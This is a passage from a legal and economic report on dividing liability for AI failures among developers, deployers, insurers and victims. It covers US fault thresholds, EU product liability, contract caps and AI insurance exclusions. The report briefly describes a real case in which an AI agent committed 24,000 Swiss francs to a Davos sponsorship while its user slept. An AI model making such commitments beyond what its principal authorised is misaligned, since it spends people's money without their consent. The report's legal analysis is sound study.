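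English courts apply joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause the same damage. Many American states apply it only to a defendant whose share of responsibility reaches a threshold. The threshold is more than 50% in Texas, where the courier's accident happened, and at least 60% in Pennsylvania. In both states, a developer with 60% of the fault would owe the whole loss, while a deployer with the other 40% would owe only its share.

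Under a liability threshold, a small change in how a jury divides responsibility can shift millions of dollars. If a Texas jury assigned the developer 51% of the responsibility and the deployer still had only $1 million, the developer would pay $9 million. At 49%, the developer would pay $4.9 million and the bystander would lose $4.1 million.

Courts sometimes add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court combined the shares because an employer is legally responsible for its employees, and the total of 64% made the employer liable for all the damages. A courier firm could be in the same position if its remote supervisor ignored an alarm.

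Other rules divide the unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. Suppose the cyclist had been riding without lights and the jury set the shares at 60% for the developer, 30% for the courier firm and 10% for the cyclist. The courier firm owes $3 million but pays only $1 million. The developer and the cyclist would split the remaining $2 million six to one, in proportion to their fault, and the cyclist would collect about $8.7 million in all. The cyclist would collect $9 million under joint and several liability and $7 million under several liability alone.

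Contribution is also often unavailable when the injured person works for the deployer. In most American states an injured worker cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces that claim, and the maker of the machine usually cannot recover contribution from the employer either. If a factory's AI-controlled robot hurts an employee, the developer may therefore have to pay for the factory's share of the fault.

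### Can the storm take a share?

American courts normally assign percentages of fault to people and companies but not to a storm, which cannot be careless or pay damages. In an ordinary verdict, the two companies would split the full $10 million, even though the storm contributed to the loss.

A defendant can still reduce what it owes if it can separate part of the loss and show that the storm would have caused that part anyway. The judges in *Kennedy*, the Missouri case about the silted-up river, accepted this in principle. Suppose floodwater had already done $2.5 million of damage to the bystander's house before the car came through the wall. The companies would then divide the remaining $7.5 million, as in the fourth row of the table. If the whole $10 million is for one spinal injury, the companies can't separate out a part caused by the storm, so they get no reduction.

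France's highest court once went further. In the *Lamoricière* case (1951), about a ship that sank in a storm, it approved a ruling that the shipowner should pay only a fifth of the loss because force majeure accounted for the rest. French courts later abandoned this approach. Giving nature a share of the loss leaves the bystander to absorb that share, even though the bystander is the only party who could have done nothing about the storm. Dellinger's proposal to share the cost of extreme weather is easier to defend, because it concerns two parties to a contract who could both have planned for such weather.

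The last row cannot apply on these facts, because a jury that has found both companies' carelessness to be a cause cannot also find that nature was the sole cause. The bystander would recover nothing only if the jury found that the storm would have done the same harm without the AI system, or that neither company was careless and no strict rule applied. The second finding is more likely.

### Colorado's rule for automated decisions

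Colorado has enacted a statute that divides fault between AI developers and deployers, but it would not help the bystander. *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, credit and education. Its rule on fault applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination under state law.

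In those claims, a court must divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". The statute creates no new joint and several liability, so any such liability must come from Colorado's existing law. A deployer also cannot excuse itself by saying that software made the decision.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and the software wrongly marks down people who studied abroad, most of whom share a national origin. The developer states in its manual that it tested the software only on graduates of American universities. The developer would argue that the employer used the software outside its documented purpose, and the employer could bear the whole loss.

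The word "or" in that list weakens the argument. If the developer's sales brochure promised a fair ranking of applicants from anywhere, the developer had advertised the employer's use, regardless of what was in the manual. A developer therefore cannot easily sell a system for every use and then limit it to a few in the documentation.

Colorado also voids contract terms that make a developer or deployer cover the other's share of liability for the discrimination, though both may buy insurance. A large developer therefore cannot use its bargaining power to shift its share to the deployer. An exception protects a developer that met its duties under the act if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend.

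The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act gives victims no new right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce its rules on disclosure and human review. In October 2026 the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the phrase is undefined and that the office is not bound by it later.

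The statute expressly preserves product liability law. If the courier's accident had happened in Denver, a court would apply Colorado's ordinary injury law, not the new act.

### Europe makes the developer pay first

A European court would first consider the developer's liability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive for products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

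If the courier's car had hit the cyclist in Munich in 2027 and caused a €10 million loss, the developer, as the manufacturer, would owe the cyclist the full amount, even without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer can reduce what it owes by proving that the victim was at fault, but not by proving that somebody else was. The 60/40 split would matter only afterwards, when the developer might try to recover €4 million from the courier firm under German law.

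The directive does not normally make deployers liable. But a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the system and presents itself as the maker, or if it substantially modifies the system without the developer's consent and then puts it to use. A courier firm that retrained the driving software on its own routes would risk being treated as a manufacturer. When several companies are liable, the victim can collect the whole loss from any of them. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to seek repayment from that company, but the agreement does not affect the victim's claim.

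Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle, here the courier firm, liable for injuries without proof of fault unless force majeure caused the accident. The cyclist in Munich would therefore have strict liability claims against both the developer and the courier firm, while in San Antonio the only such claim would be against the developer.

The directive's list of defences does not include natural events, and member states cannot normally add to it. A storm can still affect the result, because the cyclist has to prove that the car lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and the court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use. A developer could fairly argue that nobody expects a car to survive a flood that carries away houses, but it would have more trouble defending a car that detected deep water and drove in.

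Proving a defect should be easier than in an American negligence claim. Once the cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. The developer may rebut either presumption.

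Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and it excludes property used solely for work. The courier firm could not use it to recover the value of its parcels. If the bystander in the $10 million example were a company with a wrecked warehouse, it could not claim either.

### Updates and the development-risk defence

Software can become dangerous after it is sold, so the directive makes the developer responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety, for as long as it controls the product. A developer keeps control while it can send updates. If a developer learned from a flood in San Antonio that its cars drive into deep water but did not update its cars in Munich, it could not avoid liability by showing that the cars had met every expectation when it sold them.

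Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. A routine software repair probably would not count, because the new directive's definition of a substantial modification requires a change that creates or increases a risk.

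The development-risk defence is the closest to "nobody could have known". A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anybody to discover the defect, either when it put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. The text joins the two periods with "or", so a developer might argue that only knowledge at the time of sale matters. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would let a developer ignore later research while it was still sending updates.

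The standard is what science had established, whether or not the developer had read it. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced, provided it was accessible. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice. A developer selling storm forecasts to ports, for example, could not rely on being unaware of published experiments in which AI weather models underestimated the strongest winds.

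This defence also depends on how generally the risk is described. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. The English High Court rejected the defence because doctors knew that some bags carried the virus. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its AI system misreads some unfamiliar scenes could not use the defence merely because it had no way of knowing which ones.

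The defence would be more useful for a kind of failure that was new to science. In late 2013 researchers reported that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. A company that had sold such a network in 2012 could have argued that nobody knew about this weakness. But the test is whether the defect was discoverable, and a claimant could reply that anyone with the network and some mathematics could have found it. The defence is much less likely to work for ordinary out-of-distribution failures, such as those caused by fog, floods or a new hospital scanner.

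Member states may also remove the defence. They can keep existing exclusions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026, and can introduce new ones only for specific categories of product, in the public interest and in proportion to the aim. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the 1985 directive. Germany's draft law kept it except for genetic engineering, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* records that the Dutch government saw no reason to exclude it. A developer could therefore have the defence for the same software in one country and not in another.

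### National laws are late

A directive binds governments, so a victim normally cannot sue a company under it until the country has passed its own law. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

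Austria is further behind. Its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Around September, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, and France was still at the working group and consultation stage.

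Courts in countries that are late to implement the directive will have to read their existing laws in line with it as far as possible. This may work for the general idea of a defect, but a judge can't easily read the new duty to disclose evidence into an old statute. A cyclist hit in Vienna in January could therefore have a weaker claim than one hit in Munich on the same day.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

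The EU's AI Act regulates safety and does not divide damages, but its duties show what lawmakers expect of each company. They apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or helps keep a city's water supply safe. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must assess foreseeable risks, test the system, and give the deployer instructions that describe its accuracy and when it may become dangerous. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it, and tell the developer about risks it notices. Separate vehicle rules govern most aspects of self-driving cars.

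Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for systems like these and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

Once the duties apply, they should affect claims for damages. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A provider whose instructions omitted a known weakness could face this presumption. The deployer is not normally liable under the directive, so the presumption does not apply to it, but a court hearing a negligence claim could treat its failure to monitor the system as evidence of carelessness.

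### What jurors do with the machine's share

American law leaves the percentages of fault to juries. Jurors may want to blame the AI system itself, but a verdict form has no place for it because it is not a legal person. A juror may still think the AI acted alone, even though California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that. Nguyen and colleagues tested where people place the blame.

Researchers recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four short stories about accidents with generative AI. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to stage a fake kidnapping. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The participants learned simplified legal tests for fault and then divided 100% of the blame among the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the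 system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again among the other three.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm. In the leaked manuscript and data loss stories, 37% to 40% of answers gave the system some fault, compared with 10% to 16% in the two stories where the company had not contributed.

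In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73%), part of the system's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because a juror who scales up everyone's share in proportion also raises the victim's. After allowing for such scaling, the researchers still found extra blame moving to the victim or the user in 27% of cases.

One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. With the system excluded, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. On a $10 million loss, the victim would bear $2.5 million under the second split, compared with $1 million if the company had absorbed the system's share.

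The study does not separate developers from deployers, but its "user" is often in the same position as the courier firm in this report's example, as with the editor who fed a manuscript to a chatbot. If real juries behave the same way, a deployer might pay for some of the blame that jurors feel towards the machine. But the participants read a paragraph and decided alone, whereas real jurors would hear evidence for days and deliberate together. The fictional companies also had no lawyers to argue that the other company was at fault.

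In the last stage, the researchers told some participants about rules with sharp thresholds and showed them how their percentages would translate into money. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. One person raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything, and explained the change with a new assumption about what the company had promised. Together, the threshold rules made a result in the victim's favour 3.9 percentage points more likely.

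Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. The evidence supports this only weakly. For the 51% threshold, the estimated effect was 6.8 points, with a margin of error that ran from a small fall to a rise of almost 15. Their other argument is stronger. Joint liability would protect the victim when blame moves to a user who has no money, although it would not help when blame moves to the victim.

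### Fault by type of interaction

*Acting with AI* proposes dividing fault according to how the person and the system were working together when things went wrong. If the person controlled each step and used the AI as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would apply. If the system abandoned the task and pursued an aim that nobody had given it, the developer would be strictly liable and the user would not be liable at all.

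Most disputes would fall between these extremes, where a person sets a goal and the system chooses the means. In one real case, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The proposal compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal but not the method. Responsibility would usually fall on the company that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. He would share it if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend his money.

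When a professional acts on an AI system's advice, the division of the loss depends on what the professional could see. If diagnostic software marks a reading as uncertain and the doctor ignores the mark, the doctor is mainly at fault. If the software presents a guess as if it were certain, the developer bears more of the blame.

The courier's car fits the description of a system that chooses its own means, because the firm told it to deliver a parcel and the software chose to enter the water. The scheme would therefore assign most of the fault to the developer. That seems right for the decision to drive into the water, but less so for the firm's decision to send the car out during two flash flood warnings, which was careless whatever the car did later. Courts normally count everyone's contributions, so a rule that assigned the accident to one type of interaction could miss the firm's part.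 The proposal reduces this problem by classifying each step separately, but it gives no method for turning the steps into percentages of fault.

*Operational Agency* would have courts draw a graph of the causal links among developers, companies that adapt a model, deployers and users. The graph could help a jury notice a party it might otherwise overlook, such as a contractor that had retrained the model. Deciding how much weight each link deserves would still require judgment.

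### Evidence that would move the percentages

The 60/40 division in the example is an assumption, and a few documents could reverse it. A written operating limit helps the developer most when it is specific. A dispatcher can check a limit such as "Do not operate after more than 30 millimetres of rain in an hour", while "Avoid severe weather" offers very little guidance. A firm that ignored the rainfall limit would struggle to keep its share at 40%. The developer could lose this protection if its advertising promised an all-weather vehicle.

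The developer's test records also matter. If they show that the car had failed in 20 millimetres of rain, and the manual set the limit at 30, the limit becomes evidence against the developer. If the developer had never tested beyond 30 and clearly told the firm so, the firm knowingly risked other people's safety by using the car in heavier rain.

Warnings given during the trip are strong evidence if somebody could act on them. Suppose the software stopped at the edge of the water, asked a remote supervisor whether to go on, and got approval. That approval counts against the deployer, but it counts for less if the system had sent a hundred similar requests that day and nearly all were false alarms, because the developer chose a threshold that led people to approve by habit. *Acting with AI* suggests that a confirmation should be specific to the risk, so a general permission accepted at installation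 would not be enough.

Monitoring can increase either party's share of the loss. A developer that receives data from every car may be the only party that knows cars in other cities have entered floodwater, and its share should rise if it kept quiet. A deployer that switched off the data connection, or delayed an update for a week to avoid disruption, should take more of the blame for problems the developer could not see or fix as a result.

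Many of these points depend on the logs, which the developer usually controls. *Acting with AI* would let a court draw an adverse inference from missing or selective logs, meaning that the judge or jury may assume the missing records would have hurt the party responsible for them. Without this inference, a developer could benefit from keeping poor records, and the jury would be left with the most visible evidence, which is often the dispatcher's decision that evening.

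Local knowledge tends to count against the deployer. A jury would expect the courier firm to keep its cars away from the underpass, which its drivers know floods. But if the firm had told the developer about the flooding in March and the developer had not added it to the car's map by April, that knowledge would count against the developer.

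## How do contracts and insurance move the loss?

A jury's 60/40 split determines what the developer and the deployer each owe the bystander, but the two companies usually signed a contract before the accident, and its terms can move most of the loss from one to the other. An insurer may then pay its policyholder's share, unless the policy excludes AI.

### What the developer promises

Developers of general-purpose AI promise very little about how well it will work. In the May 2025 version of its agreement for business customers, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but otherwise supplies them "as is" and does not guarantee accurate output. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic also supplies its services "as is" and does not warrant that their output is "accurate, complete or error-free".

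Under these terms a wrong answer usually breaks no promise, so the deployer has no contract claim. But OpenAI's undertaking about documentation would give the deployer a claim if, for example, the documentation stated that a model could read photographs taken at night and it could not.

Restrictions on use work much like a vehicle's operating limits. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid hospitals to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images. A hospital that did so would look careless in court. It would also have to cover OpenAI's costs if the patient sued, because business customers agree to pay for third-party claims related to any use that breaks the agreement.

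The same terms make people who use OpenAI's AI agents responsible for supervising them and for what they do. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently tend to make users responsible for correctness, safety and legal compliance. The documents treat an agent's work as the user's own, however little the user supervised it. This approach suits a tool that suggests a line of code much better than one that plans and carries out a long task alone.

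### Indemnities and caps

Suppose the deployer in the $10 million example had agreed to indemnify the developer, that is, to cover the developer's liability. The bystander collects $6 million from the developer and $4 million from the deployer. The developer then recovers its $6 million from the deployer, which bears the whole $10 million although the jury assigned it 40% of the fault.

A liability cap can have nearly the same effect. Suppose there is no indemnity, but the contract limits what the developer owes the deployer to $0.5 million. Under joint and several liability, the bystander collects the full $10 million from the deployer. The deployer then seeks the developer's 60% share, $6 million, but recovers only $0.5 million and bears the remaining $9.5 million.

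Who bears the loss here depends on whom the bystander chooses to collect from. If the bystander had collected the $10 million from the developer, and the cap limited both companies' liability equally, the developer could have recovered only $0.5 million from the deployer and would have lost $9.5 million. A developer can avoid this by combining a cap with an indemnity that the cap does not limit. OpenAI and Anthropic exempt indemnities from their caps.

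| Contract terms | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Bystander bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $6 million | $4 million | nothing |
| Deployer indemnifies developer | nothing | $10 million | nothing |
| Deployer pays bystander in full, its claim capped at $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | nothing |
| Deployer indemnifies developer but has only $1 million, several liability | $5.4 million | $1 million | $3.6 million |

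Anthropic and OpenAI both cap liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A courier firm that paid $2,000 a month for an AI service could recover at most $24,000, and would bear $9,976,000 of a $10 million loss. Anthropic applies its cap to claims for negligence and strict product liability, even where the damage was foreseeable. OpenAI limits liability "under the Agreement", so a deployer could argue that the cap does not cover a contribution claim, which comes from injury law. OpenAI also lifts its cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

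The two indemnities differ more. OpenAI's customers must cover any third-party claim related to the applications they build with its models. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they supply or to use that breaks its policies, which would leave out many ordinary accidents. A lawyer might still argue that a camera image of a flooded road is data the customer supplied. In return, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, which would not help a courier whose car hit a cyclist.

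The dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike shows how far a liability cap can fall below the loss. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights and put its losses above $500 million (Allotey, 2025, *Downtime And Disasters*). CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta's lawsuit included a claim of gross negligence, which many caps do not cover.

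### Does force majeure cover a wrong answer?

OpenAI's force majeure clause excuses "failures or delays" that result from conditions beyond a party's reasonable control, such as acts of God and power failures. Anthropic's clause lists no events and excuses "failure or delay in performance" to the extent that circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control caused it.

If a hurricane cuts the power to a data centre and a hospital cannot reach its diagnostic software for a day, both clauses should protect the developer. Suppose instead that the data centre keeps running, but the storm forces the hospital to use an old portable scanner and the software misreads the unfamiliar images. Under wording like Anthropic's, there is no failure in performance to excuse, because the software gave an answer and the contract never promised a correct one.

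OpenAI's wording gives a developer a slightly stronger case, because it does not tie "failures" to performance. A developer could argue that the misreading was a failure that resulted from the storm. The hospital would reply that the error was within the developer's control, since the developer chose the training data and could have made the software refuse unusual scans. The hospital has the better argument, because the events OpenAI lists, such as earthquakes and power failures, interrupt a service. The events Allotey finds in technology contracts generally, including cyberattacks and telecommunications failures, do the same.

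A force majeure clause might not excuse a developer that failed to prepare, even for an outage. Rioters burned down a Sony warehouse in London in 2011, and the owners of the goods inside sued. The English High Court rejected Sony's force majeure defence in 2020 because Sony had not taken reasonable precautions against fire.

Under terms like these, a developer loses little if its force majeure defence fails. The deployer must still show that the developer broke a promise in the contract, and can then usually recover no more than a year's fees.

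### The bystander who signed nothing

The bystander in the $10 million example did not sign the contract, so they can sue either company, and neither the cap nor the indemnity limits what they can recover. OpenAI's agreement expressly gives third parties no rights, and the same principle prevents it from removing rights they already have.

An indemnity can still hurt the bystander when the deployer is short of money. Suppose each company owes the bystander only its own share, and the deployer's share is $4 million but it has only $1 million. Without an indemnity, the bystander gets the $1 million and loses $3 million. With one, the deployer also owes the developer $6 million. If the bystander and the developer split the $1 million in proportion to their claims, the bystander gets only $400,000 and loses $3.6 million.

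Legislatures and courts override some contract terms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured person by contract. In the United Kingdom, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. California's Civil Code voids terms that excuse a party's own fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this covers caps on damages as well as complete exclusions. In Texas, an indemnity covers the developer's own negligence only if the contract states this expressly, so a vaguely worded clause might not move the $6 million.

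Most of these rules protect injured people or punish deliberate wrongdoing, and they leave two companies largely free to decide which of them pays for ordinary carelessness. Colorado's ban on shifting liability for discrimination is a rare exception, but it would not cover losses from a flood.

### How much do companies bargain?

Companies can put a price on risk before anyone is hurt. Suppose the yearly chance of a $10 million flood accident is one in 1,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, and a developer that keeps the risk will add about that much to the lease. If the courier firm could halve the chance by checking the weather forecast, the risk would cost it only $5,000 a year. Both companies would gain if the courier accepted the risk in return for a discount of $8,000 a year.

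Caps also have a reasonable purpose. A developer with 1,000 customers paying $24,000 each receives $24 million a year, and three such accidents would cost more than that. Customers can sometimes buy more protection. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that developers sell more expensive enterprise contracts with higher caps.

Some large customers do negotiate. Shelkey (2026), a Morgan Lewis lawyer who handles such deals, reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that more contracts now include accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix output that falls short, at least where the AI does critical work. A hospital could use a threshold to cover the failures discussed here, for example by requiring a minimum score on scans from a new machine.

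Negotiators seldom seem to include AI-specific terms in contracts. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (May 2026) reviewed more than 670 technology services and development agreements signed since the beginning of 2023 and found such terms "rarely appearing". The review covered publicly filed agreements, which tend to be large deals between companies with good lawyers, so weak bargaining power is unlikely to explain the result. Outdated contracts are a more likely explanation. The law firm Baker Donelson finds that many suppliers add AI features to existing software without properly updating the contract. General clauses written for ordinary software then determine who pays when the AI fails.

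Standard terms are less generous to customers for AI than for other software. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In its sample, 88% of AI suppliers capped their own liability, compared with 81% of online software suppliers generally. Other gaps were wider. Only 17% of the AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, against 42% of the others, and only 17% promised that the supplier would obey all applicable laws, against 36%. In addition, 92% claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needed, against a market average of 63%. Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, so small differences mean little.

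Bargaining power matters most for small customers, who usually click to accept a standard form. Pandit and Blankvoort (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, studied the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's point of view. All six disclaimed the quality of the service, even for paying users. They also made users solely responsible for whether the output met the provider's rules, although users have no control over how the model works. A five-person courier firm is in much the same position, because it cannot price a risk that only the developer has measured, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice.

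OpenAI and Anthropic also send most disputes with business customers to private arbitration, so deployers who challenge these clauses will seldom produce a public ruling that later deployers can use.

Lawyers who advise customers propose a higher liability cap as a compromise. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) argues that a supplier whose AI injures an outsider should not be able to cap its contribution and leave its customer to pay the rest. If the supplier will not agree to unlimited liability, the article suggests a "supercap", a higher limit for particular kinds of harm. With a supercap of five times the ordinary limit, the developer in the $10 million example would pay $2.5 million and the deployer $7.5 million, still almost twice the deployer's 40% share.

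### Insurers move to exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies neither included nor excluded AI risk because they did not mention AI, which insurers call "silent AI". Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a recent report that put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI in such policies. Silence usually helps the deployer, since a policy that covers bodily injury without mentioning the cause should cover an injury that an AI system caused.

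In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the policy most businesses hold for injuries to outsiders. One of them, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A broader form also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, says she is seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms.

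The exclusions apply to generative AI, which the office defines as a model trained on data with the ability to "create content or responses". Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the examples as text, images, audio, video and code. Software that writes a report on a scan fits the definition easily. A detector that only raises an alarm at standing water is harder to classify, because an insurer could call the alarm a "response", while the deployer would say it is nothing like the listed examples. American courts generally read unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the deployer would have a fair chance of avoiding the exclusion.

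The exclusions may not matter for the cyclist in the courier example, because general liability policies normally leave road accidents to motor insurance. But Texas requires only $30,000 of motor cover for one person's injuries. The exclusions matter more if a warehouse lets an AI agent run its heating and the agent mishandles a record cold spell, starting a fire that injures a neighbour.

Fenwick, a law firm, compares these changes with cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded the risk from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Douglas interviewed, doubts that AI will follow the same path, because businesses use it for almost everything. She would prefer that insurers adapt their existing policies, but expects them to move slowly until a large loss forces them to move faster.

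### Cover for a model that underperforms

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure, a policy that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed level. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling similar cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

Whether such a policy helps after an out-of-distribution failure depends on how the insurer measures performance. Suppose a hospital's software reads 100,000 scans a year with a 2% error rate, and the policy pays if the yearly rate rises above 3%. During a storm the hospital uses its old scanner for 500 scans, and the software gets half of them wrong. That adds 240 errors to the usual 2,000, which raises the yearly rate only to 2.24%. The insurer pays nothing, although one of those errors may have killed a patient. A hospital worried about storms would need a policy that measures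 performance during the storm or covers the resulting injuries.

### Who is left without cover

Small deployers are the most likely to discover an exclusion too late. An insurer can add one at renewal, and MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* warns that many small business owners do not know their policy may contain it. The National Law Review article advises customers to require the developer to carry insurance for professional errors, cyber incidents and media claims. This advice is sensible for a data breach, but such policies often exclude bodily injury.

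An exclusion also shifts the loss to the bystander when the deployer can't pay. In the several-liability example, a $5 million policy would have paid the deployer's $4 million share in full. With an AI exclusion, the bystander can collect that share only from the deployer's own $1 million and loses $3 million, or $3.6 million if the deployer had also promised to indemnify the developer.

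## Would these defences let developers escape, and what rules would prevent it?

When an insurer, a deployer or a bystander bears part of the loss from an AI failure, the developer has less reason to prevent it. Economists judge a liability rule by what it leads companies to do before an accident. By that standard, excusing a developer because of a storm is sometimes harmless and sometimes very harmful.

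### The cost of care and the cost of accidents

Faure and colleagues set out the standard economic model. The social cost of accidents is wx + p(x)A, where x is the amount of care, w is the price of each unit of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and A is the loss if one occurs. More care is worthwhile until one more unit costs as much as the expected harm it prevents, which is when w = −p′(x)A. Here p′(x) is the change in the probability of an accident from one more unit of care.

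Suppose a developer plans to lease driving software to courier firms, and there is a 5% chance that some weakness in heavy rain will cause a $100 million loss. A $2 million test programme would find and repair most such weaknesses, cutting the chance to 1%. Without the programme, the expected social cost is $5 million. With it, the cost is $3 million, made up of $2 million for the tests and $1 million of expected harm. A further $2 million programme that cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% would not be worth running, because it would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm.

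Strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to run the first programme, as long as courts apply them accurately. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so it has to care about the total. Under negligence, it tests to avoid being found careless. But a careful developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so victims bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm. The developer may also lease more cars in rainy cities than it would if it had to cover that cost.

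### When excusing the developer does no harm

The legal economists William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1983 that making people pay for an act of God achieves nothing, because liability could not prevent future ones. In their model, a true act of God is an event whose probability and harm stay the same however much care the defendant takes.

It could also drive out useful businesses. Suppose a small company sells storm forecasts to ports for $1 million a year, and the forecasts save the ports $10 million. If courts made the company pay for all storm damage at those ports, including damage no forecast could have prevented, and this averaged $3 million a year, the company would close and the ports would lose the $10 million. The economist Steven Shavell calls this danger "crushing liability".

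Omri Ben-Shahar, another legal economist, ties liability to whether a different level of care would have changed the harm. Faure and colleagues would have courts ask whether the operator could, despite the natural event, have taken worthwhile measures to prevent the accident or limit the damage. If so, they consider it inefficient to excuse the operator merely because nature was involved. An AI system's mistakes will rarely qualify for the excuse, because some worthwhile precaution would usually have lowered the risk.

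### When the excuse discourages testing

Foreseeability is a harder limit to justify. Shavell treats an unforeseeable event as one whose probability the defendant underestimated. If a company believes an accident cannot happen, the threat of liability for it will not change the company's behaviour, so excusing the company does not seem to weaken deterrence.

This reasoning treats the company's ignorance as fixed. But Shavell himself noted that a foreseeability limit might make people think less carefully about what their actions could cause, and Ben-Shahar argued that liability for unforeseen harm can encourage people to find out more. Both points apply strongly to an AI developer, which largely decides how much to learn about its system before selling it.

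The $2 million test programme repairs most of the weaknesses, but it also makes the remaining failures foreseeable, because the developer now has a report about them. If the developer must pay for every failure a court calls foreseeable, and courts never excuse failures it didn't test for, testing costs it $3 million in total and not testing costs $5 million, so it tests.

Now suppose that courts excuse 60% of untested failures as unforeseeable. A developer that doesn't test then pays 40% of $5 million, or $2 million, which is $1 million less than it would pay if it tested. The social cost rises from $3 million to $5 million, of which victims bear $3 million. Not testing saves the developer money whenever courts excuse more than 40% of untested failures, because at 40% it pays $3 million either way.

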